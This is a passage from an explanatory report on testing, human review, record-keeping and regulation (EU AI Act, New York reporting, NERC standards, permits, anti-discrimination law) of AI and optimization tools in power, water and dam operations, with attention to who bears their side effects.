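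A simulation can show whether those cuts would relieve the grid, but it can show that one of the circuits supplies a nursing home only if someone has added the nursing home to the model. PJM would need to get that information from the local utilities, because it doesn't have data on individual customers.

Simulations can be wrong even about harms they include. Simethy and colleagues tested a learned model of a wastewater plant, and it classified most of the settings that broke the nitrous oxide limit as acceptable.

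### Running beside the old system

An operator can next run the tool in shadow mode, which means feeding it live data and recording its decisions without carrying them out. This reveals late or broken sensor readings and cases where the tool and the old system disagree. It can't reveal how equipment or people would respond to the tool's decisions. The two-site cooling controller's team had to alternate control day by day to find that out. Shadow mode may also miss rare events, since a three-month run has only about a 5 percent chance of including something that happens once every five years.

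Operators also need people to check a monitoring tool's results and procedures for acting on them. Without these, even an accurate tool may not prevent any harm. After a member defaulted, PJM built a tool that flagged unusual bids in one of its financial markets. Volunteers watched its dashboards when they had time, and changes in the market data kept breaking the charts. PJM also had no procedure for responding to an unusual bid, which isn't evidence of wrongdoing by itself. Another tool showed changes in electricity demand as a storm crossed the region, but it gave no guidance on how to respond, and PJM discontinued it.

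A slow decline in a model's performance is especially easy to miss. Walter and colleagues write that it can be hard to tell when a model has become bad enough to retrain or replace with a backup. An operator could avoid arguing about this later by deciding in advance what error level requires action and who must take it.

### Limited control

Operators first see the real effects of a tool acting without approval during limited closed-loop control. They can restrict the tool's hours, settings or number of sites. Swissgrid, for instance, gave its tool one narrow task, and operators review the results afterwards.

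A small trial can still miss rare harms. If a utility adjusts the thermostats in 1,000 homes for a summer and nobody falls ill, it can be 95 percent confident only that illness would occur in fewer than about 3 homes per 1,000. In a programme with 150,000 homes, that could still mean up to about 450 homes with a case. A trial also can't show harms that appear only when many devices act together or that build up over years, such as falling groundwater.

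### What the grid's reliability body advises

In 2024, NERC published a nonbinding white paper on AI in real-time operations. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, the paper came out as many new products were appearing and the grid was becoming more complex.

More recent guidance covers control-room tools only briefly. In March 2026, Dziho advised companies to use clean data with a clear owner, make models explainable, have people review the models' recommendations, control access and fit AI into NERC's existing rules. Texas RE rates AI as a moderate risk to the grid. In May 2026, a NERC working group published another voluntary guideline, which Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* describes as covering data centres and other large customers. The NERC guideline doesn't replace the white paper, because it covers AI as a source of demand, not as a tool for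 operators.

### Does human approval catch mistakes?

PJM and Texas RE both want people to review AI recommendations, but a reviewer needs time and a way to check them. An operator can't work out by hand whether a load-shedding plan handles ten possible failures, and would have to run the plan through conventional software, which would check the equipment limits but not who loses power.

PJM also kept people in charge of reading utilities' outage requests to find the ones that involve switching on new equipment, a process that Walter and colleagues call error-prone and slow. PJM tested learned models for this but decided against them, partly because requests from different companies needed different preparation, which could have introduced bias.

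Experiments on grid operators seem to be scarce, so most of the evidence comes from other jobs. People show automation bias when they follow a machine's advice instead of judging for themselves. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks in which they had no expertise or stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on work from their own field. These results are encouraging for control rooms, but 13 studies are not many, and an operator on a night shift may be less alert than an expert in an experiment.

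Time pressure makes people less accurate. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, an experiment with about 45 people, accuracy fell from 90.4 percent under low pressure to 83.7 percent under high pressure. Missed targets rose by 9.4 percentage points and false alarms by only 4.0. People were also slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3 percent) than without one (88.3 percent). It is less clear whether pressure makes people trust a machine more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which pressure reduced it.

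Some grid staff have little time per decision even on an ordinary day. Analysts at California's grid operator spend about 40 hours reviewing each day's 700 outage requests, or under three and a half minutes per request. A working group on AI in grid operation at CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, hoped AI tools would ease data overload and operators' mental workload. Swissgrid's advisory tool instead added to operators' workload, because they had to find time to read its advice.

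A second reviewer may help less than expected. *Check the box!* reports that crews in a flight simulator were as prone to automation bias as people deciding alone. Participants did better when researchers warned them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. In another simulator study, making people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions also reduced the bias.

Studies conflict on whether explanations help people judge an AI's recommendations. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. The explanations did not make people more accurate than seeing only the AI's answer and its confidence. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people chose between the automation's recommended plan and an alternative. More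 transparency helped them choose correctly, but information about the automation's confidence did not. Operators therefore can't assume that an explanation screen makes approval safer, and should test it with deliberately wrong advice.

The same experiment used a measure that would suit control rooms, because it separates good judgement from a habit of agreeing:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of good plans that a reviewer approves, F is the share of bad plans, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Suppose one plan in 100 is bad:

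| | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | All plans approved | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 98% | 90% | 97.9% | 0.77 |
| Reviewer B | 95% | 20% | 94.3% | 2.49 |

A lets through more than four times as many bad plans as B, but a manager who tracked only the overall approval rate would see little difference between them. B also rejects more good plans, which takes extra time.

Operators could measure reliance directly. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI. Half the slides had a ten-second countdown. The experiment measured how far the AI's advice moved each person:

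reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

Suppose an operator first thinks that 20 MW of load shedding is enough, the tool advises 50 MW, and the operator settles on 44 MW. The operator moved 24 MW toward the advice and stopped 6 MW short of it, so reliance is 24/(6 + 24) = 0.8. A high value isn't bad if the advice was right, so *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a stricter measure, which counts only the cases in which a person was right at first and then adopted the system's mistake.

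*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes regular drills to find out whether staff rely too much on AI. A control room could insert faulty plans into a training session and count how many the reviewers approve. The drill would need many faulty plans, since a reviewer who catches all of 20 could still miss up to 14 percent in the long run.

Tests with a utility's own staff matter because the people in published studies differ so much from control-room operators. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* tested 204 students in an air-traffic simulation. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* studied professional air traffic controllers, but only 14, all men.

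### Can anyone reconstruct the decision afterwards?

Operators often don't check, according to an expert whom Wilden cites in October 2026. The expert thinks few utilities could work out later which information an AI system had used, what action it took and why. This is one person's judgement, but it fits other reports that AI use is spreading quickly. Jeremy Renshaw, who directs AI work at the Electric Power Research Institute, told Utility Dive that executives who were sceptical even five years ago now use AI in innovative projects. New York's regulators have started to audit utilities' use of AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*).

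Rerunning the software after an incident may not reproduce its decision. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that an AI system's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies as well as on the model, which may give different outputs for the same input. A utility therefore needs to save:

- the input data as it stood at the time, including any errors
- the version of the model, its settings and its limits
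- the recommendation and the main alternatives
- what the operator saw, and whether the operator accepted it
- what happened next

A utility can easily lose the data it needs to investigate a bad recommendation. Suppose a faulty sensor reads 25°C on a 35°C day, so a tool recommends too little generation, and staff later correct the reading in the database. If the utility keeps only the corrected data, the tool will give sensible advice when investigators rerun it, and they may blame the operator.

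Operators can also easily lose track of which version of a model they are running. Utilities keep an official record of the software on their control systems under CIP-010, a NERC security standard. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a blog post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier's update can change how an AI tool behaves without changing anything in that record. The utility's change review may then miss the update, and tests of the old version would be weak evidence of how the new one behaves.

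Utilities have to keep these records for longer than errors take to surface. ERCOT's rule-based checks can miss a data error for over six months, so if staff delete logs after 90 days, the relevant log could be gone before anyone notices the error. The records are often small enough to keep. Saving every prediction the two-site cooling controller made, including those for settings it rejected, would take only about 3 gigabytes a day.

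### Do operators measure effects on people?

Published accounts from grid operators rarely mention measuring harmful side effects. ERCOT lists 14 potential uses of machine learning. The expected benefit is risk mitigation and reliability for 13 of them, and better planning of reserve power for the other. These benefits matter to everyone on the grid, but they don't show whether the same neighbourhood keeps losing power.

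Water treatment has better examples of these checks, at least for harm to rivers. The Veolia study measured ammonium in the treated water as well as electricity savings, and the plant in Rennes uses sensors to help track nitrous oxide. For building cooling, the two-site team relied on the temperature limits in the central plant and did not measure comfort in each room.

Most electric utilities already collect data that could reveal repeated outages. The usual measure, SAIDI, is the average time without power per customer in a year, so it doesn't show which customers lost power. Suppose a utility with 10,000 customers has ten one-hour outages in a year, each affecting 1,000 customers. SAIDI is one hour whether the outages rotate through the whole city or hit the same 1,000 customers every time. A less common measure, CEMI, is the share of customers with at least a chosen number of outages.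 With a threshold of four, CEMI is zero in the first case and 10 percent in the second. A utility that automated load shedding could compare each district's CEMI before and after the change.

Indoor temperature is also easy to measure in a thermostat programme, because every smart thermostat contains a thermometer. The utility could leave a random group of homes alone and compare them with the rest. In Colorado's 2022 lockout, leaving out 1,000 homes for comparison would have reduced the saving by less than 5 percent. The utility would also need to look at the hottest homes, since an average could hide them.

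Complaints can reveal problems that no sensor records, but many people don't complain, and some may not know that software caused the problem. Illness is harder to use as a warning sign because it is rare. If one home in 1,000 normally has a medical emergency on a hot day, 22,000 homes will have about 22, and chance alone could easily make that 13 or 31, so a 40 percent increase on a single day might go unnoticed. A utility that waits for a clear rise in illness will learn about dangerous heat much later than one that reads its customers' thermostats.

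## What do regulators require, and what do they miss?

Most rules for infrastructure software are meant to stop it from breaking equipment, injuring people or exceeding a listed limit. Few require anyone to check who bears the harm when the software works as designed. The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on some of these tools from December 2027, but its draft guidelines leave out most optimizers, and New York so far requires only reports. Older rules, such as grid standards and discharge permits, apply whatever software an operator uses. A tool that met every technical limit but cut power to the same district in every shortage would comply with almost all of these rules. Laws against unequal treatment are more likely to apply, though they weren't written with AI in mind.

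### Which tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic and in critical digital infrastructure, such as large data centres. The European Commission set out its interpretation of the category in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which was published on 19 May and open for consultation until 23 June. The Commission's page for the guidelines still has only the draft, so there may not be a final version yet.

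The chapter on infrastructure is in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). A system has to meet three conditions to count as high-risk:

1. Its supplier intends it as a safety component.
2. It helps to run one of the listed kinds of infrastructure.
3. Its operator is on a national list of critical entities, which each government draws up under a separate EU directive.

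The law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) that, under the third condition, the same system can be high-risk at one company and exempt at another. Suppose two neighbouring water companies use the same software to monitor pressure, and only the larger one is on the list. A burst main would flood a street just as badly in either area, but the smaller company's customers get none of the Act's high-risk protections.

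A safety component has to protect the infrastructure directly against something that would injure people or damage property. The draft lists six ways to do this. The system can detect danger, detect wear that calls for maintenance, prevent harm, limit it, reduce its consequences (with an emergency stop, for example) or supervise another safety system. Tools that only inform people or optimize cost and efficiency do not qualify. These are some of the draft's examples:

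| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdowns | Forecasting demand; warning a control room of a likely outage |
| Water | Sensing pressure in the pipes; predicting sewer overflows that affect drinking water | – |
| Gas | – | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |
| Heating | – | Robots that patrol a plant and report what they detect |
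| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Analysing traffic without changing the signals |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |

Some of these distinctions are very fine. Software that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk in one example, but similar software is exempt in another because an operator checks what it finds. Detecting wear is one of the six safety functions, yet both examples of predictive maintenance are exempt because other safeguards remain in place.

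The draft also exempts a human-supervised tool that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, but sees no direct link between the tool and the harm. That reason seems weak, because a supervisor can't easily recognize a bad forecast before acting on it.

A tool is also less likely to count as high-risk if it has a backup system. This makes sense for protecting equipment, but a backup that monitors only temperatures does not protect a stream that supplies the cooling water.

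Several tools fall outside the listed areas. "Water" means drinking water and waste water, so software that divides irrigation water among farms seems exempt. Software at a dam used only for flood control also seems exempt, although a hydropower dam could qualify as a source of electricity. The draft defines harm as injury to people or damage to property, so drying out a river would not count unless it also hurt someone or damaged their property.

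### Does an optimizer count?

The binding text is broader than the draft. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure or malfunction would endanger them. Software used only for non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the failure test can catch systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

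Software that schedules a town's pumps to cut the electricity bill could malfunction and lower the pressure enough to let dirty groundwater into the pipes. It therefore seems to count as a safety component under the amended definition, but the draft's infrastructure chapter exempts it as an optimization tool with no protective function.

The Act's list partly supports the narrower reading because it covers systems "intended" as safety components, and a supplier could argue that it never intended its pump scheduler as one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it does, an operator that relies on the draft to exempt an optimizer is taking a legal risk.

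Neither reading helps much with a tool that works correctly. In the example of districts A and B, the dispatch program put the whole shortage on B to waste slightly less power. It followed its objective, so it did not malfunction. The program might be high-risk if it also protected the grid from collapse, but its treatment of B would not affect that classification.

The program may not count as AI. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That probably excludes a conventional dispatch solver, and it certainly excludes the relays that cut off circuits in Texas and the devices that counted voltage dips in Virginia. A law on AI would therefore not have applied to the causes of most of the documented harms.

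Under the draft, a component designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as an infringement of people's rights, is not a safety component. If a supplier added a module to stop its software from cutting supply to the same district every time, the module would probably be exempt, and the Act wouldn't require anyone to test whether it worked.

### The duties and their delay

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document the system, make it keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and secure. The operator must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

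For this field, the most useful duty is risk management. The supplier has to consider foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended, including harm that occurs without a malfunction. A supplier of AI software for load shedding would have to consider people who depend on medical equipment. But the supplier usually doesn't know which streets share a circuit or where those people live, while the operator has that information or could get it.

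The amending regulation lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, inaccuracy, attacks by outsiders and lack of transparency among the risks that these duties address. Apart from bias, these are mostly ways a model can perform badly. An accurate, secure and well-documented optimizer can still have an objective that doesn't account for its effects on some people.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028.

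Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. A system already on the market by December 2027 has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the exemption covers every later copy of the same model. If a supplier sells its first pump controller in November 2027, a private water company could buy an identical one in 2035 and still be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change.

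It is less clear how this applies to a learned controller whose operator retrains it every month. Its settings may end up very different from the original ones even though its design, in the usual sense, stays the same.

### The assessment that infrastructure operators can skip

Article 27 of the AI Act does contain a duty that would suit the problem of districts A and B. It requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. They must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them and what they will do if it does. They must then report the results to a national authority.

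Article 27 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems in the critical-infrastructure category, according to the Commission's online copy of the law (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 27*). The law firm Freshfields reads the exception the same way. The July amendment changed two other paragraphs of the article and left the exception in place.

Because of the exemption, electricity companies don't have to record under this article that their software will cut B before A. Two other provisions of the Act have the same gap. People can normally demand an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, but not if it is an infrastructure system. Suppliers register infrastructure systems with national authorities instead of in the EU's database, so outsiders may not know that a system exists.

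Some secrecy is reasonable because a list of vulnerable control systems would help a saboteur. But that doesn't justify skipping the assessment, which an operator could send to a regulator in confidence.

EU privacy law fills part of the gap. A company that adjusts thermostats handles data about individual households, so it may have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which also considers risks to people's rights. A program that processes only the megawatts used by each district may handle no personal data, in which case that duty doesn't apply either.

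The July amendment makes it easier for operators to check their AI for bias, but explicitly obliges no one to do so. Operators and suppliers may now process sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could endanger people or lead to discrimination. They may do so only if other data wouldn't be enough, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. For example, an electricity company might use health data to check whether its AI cuts off power to people with ventilators more often than to their neighbours.

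### New York's reports on AI use

New York has a wider but much lighter rule. On 17 September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission decided to require utilities to report twice a year on how they use AI. Walton reports that the inquiry covers gas, water and electric utilities. The first reports were due within 60 days, or around 16 November.

According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), each utility must explain what it uses AI for and what kind of model it uses, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The regulator's concerns included privacy, fabricated AI output and new threats to critical infrastructure. The utility National Grid said it would supply the "requested inventory". King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the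 uses.

Unlike the EU, New York doesn't limit its rule to safety components. The report must also cover tools such as demand forecasts and outage models, which the European Commission's draft would exempt. This gives the regulator a chance to notice a tool before it causes an accident.

An inventory of the AI tools a utility uses doesn't show their effects. Suppose a utility trains a model on past customer phone calls to decide where to send repair crews first after a storm. Neighbourhoods where fewer people call, perhaps because they speak little English, would wait longer for repairs. The utility could truthfully report "classical machine learning, used for outage response" without revealing the delay. The regulator would also have to ask how long each neighbourhood waited.

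### Older rules that apply to any software

Regulators limited the harm infrastructure operators could do to people and rivers long before the AI Act. An advantage of these rules is that nobody needs to decide whether a program is AI. If a power line overloads or a wastewater plant discharges too much ammonium, the operator is responsible, whether a learned model, a fixed rule or a person made the decision.

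Grid reliability standards are mandatory in the United States, and fines can exceed $1 million a day. NERC writes the standards and FERC approves them. For example, the standards require operators to keep the grid secure if a single component fails and to have plans for load shedding. After the Texas blackouts, NERC tightened its emergency rules. Load-shedding plans must now keep the circuits for manual cuts separate, as far as possible, from those that serve critical customers or supply the automatic relays.

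These standards protect the grid as a whole. They are based on megawatts, voltage and frequency, so a plan that always cut power to district B could satisfy them. They also apply mainly to the high-voltage grid, while state regulators oversee the local lines that determine which streets lose power. NERC can act faster by issuing alerts, such as its 2026 alert on data centres, but the recommendations in these alerts aren't binding.

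Dam licensing does better at involving the people affected. FERC licenses most hydropower dams that the federal government doesn't own, usually for 30 to 50 years. It must give fish, wildlife and recreation equal consideration with power generation, and residents, tribes and state agencies can take part. The licence often sets a minimum flow and limits how fast the release can change.

The people who wrote a licence that old may not have anticipated what new software can do within its limits. Suppose the release from a dam must stay between 5 and 50 cubic metres per second and can't change by more than 15 per hour. Operators have always raised it once a day, for the evening peak, so nobody thought to limit the number of surges. New software follows electricity prices, which now rise and fall several times a day. It takes three hours to go from the minimum to the maximum and three to come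 back, so the software can send four surges a day down the river without breaking the licence. Anglers and young fish then face 28 surges a week instead of seven.

Discharge permits have a similar weakness when they limit an average. Suppose a wastewater plant may discharge a monthly average of 2 milligrams of ammonium per litre. A controller could discharge 1 milligram per litre for 27 days and 11 for the three days when electricity is most expensive. The average would still be 2, but the discharge on those three days could kill fish downstream. Many permits add a weekly or daily limit for this reason. These limits matter more when an optimizer runs the plant, because it would otherwise concentrate pollution into a few days whenever that saved money.

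Permits for power plants limit what each chimney emits, but they don't usually control which plant runs when. When the university's software moved its chilled-water demand to noon, more smoke reached the coal plant's neighbours. No permit covered that decision, and the coal and gas plants could both have stayed within their limits.

Consumer protection in demand response depends heavily on the terms that customers accept. Xcel defended its 2022 thermostat lockout in Colorado by pointing to its programme's terms, so the lockout would not have broken a rule that only requires a company to follow its terms. Many American states ban utilities from disconnecting people over unpaid bills during extreme heat or cold. Those bans protect households from danger even when the company has a contractual right to disconnect them, but they generally don't apply to thermostats that the company controls.

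### Britain and South Korea

In May 2025, Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI, advising companies to use it in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The fairness principle could apply to a tool like the one in districts A and B. But the guidance describes good practice and creates no new obligations, so Ofgem would have to act through the licences and consumer law that already bind the companies.

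Two older British rules deal with repeated outages more directly. The emergency code for long shortages divides customers into blocks and rotates the cuts among them, three hours at a time. Software that followed the code couldn't cut off the same district every time, even if that were cheaper. Customers who lose power four or more times in a year, for at least three hours each time, can also claim compensation. That rule counts each customer's outages, but the payment comes after the harm.

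South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers AI in energy supply and drinking-water production if it could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights. Operators of such systems must manage the risks and provide human oversight. The law also calls for an assessment of the systems' effects on people's basic rights and, unlike EU law, does not exempt infrastructure from it. But companies only have to make an effort to carry out the assessment, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

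### Laws against unequal treatment

Anti-discrimination rules are the most likely to catch a harmful tool that meets every technical limit. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case from the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. The electricity company CHEZ had mounted meters six to seven metres above the ground in a district where most residents were Roma, but at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering. A shopkeeper in the district, who was not Roma herself, complained that she couldn't read her meter.

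The court decided that she could rely on EU law against ethnic discrimination because the measure affected everyone in the district. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company had a good enough reason for the measure. The case did not involve a technical standard. If load-shedding software repeatedly cut power to a mostly Roma district, its operator could face the same kind of claim, even if the software used a conventional solver and had no data on ethnicity.

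EU discrimination law covers ethnic origin but generally not income, so it would do little for a district that was poor or at the end of a long power line. In the United States, the Federal Power Act prohibits unreasonable differences in service between localities, regardless of who lives there. It applies to transmission and wholesale electricity, and many states have similar rules for local utilities. A company could argue that the difference is reasonable because serving the district wastes more power, and a regulator would have to decide whether a 2 percent saving justifies it.

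Someone also has to prove that the same streets always lose power first, which requires several years of outage records for each neighbourhood. Lee and colleagues couldn't get such records for the Houston blackouts, and a resident would probably find it even harder.
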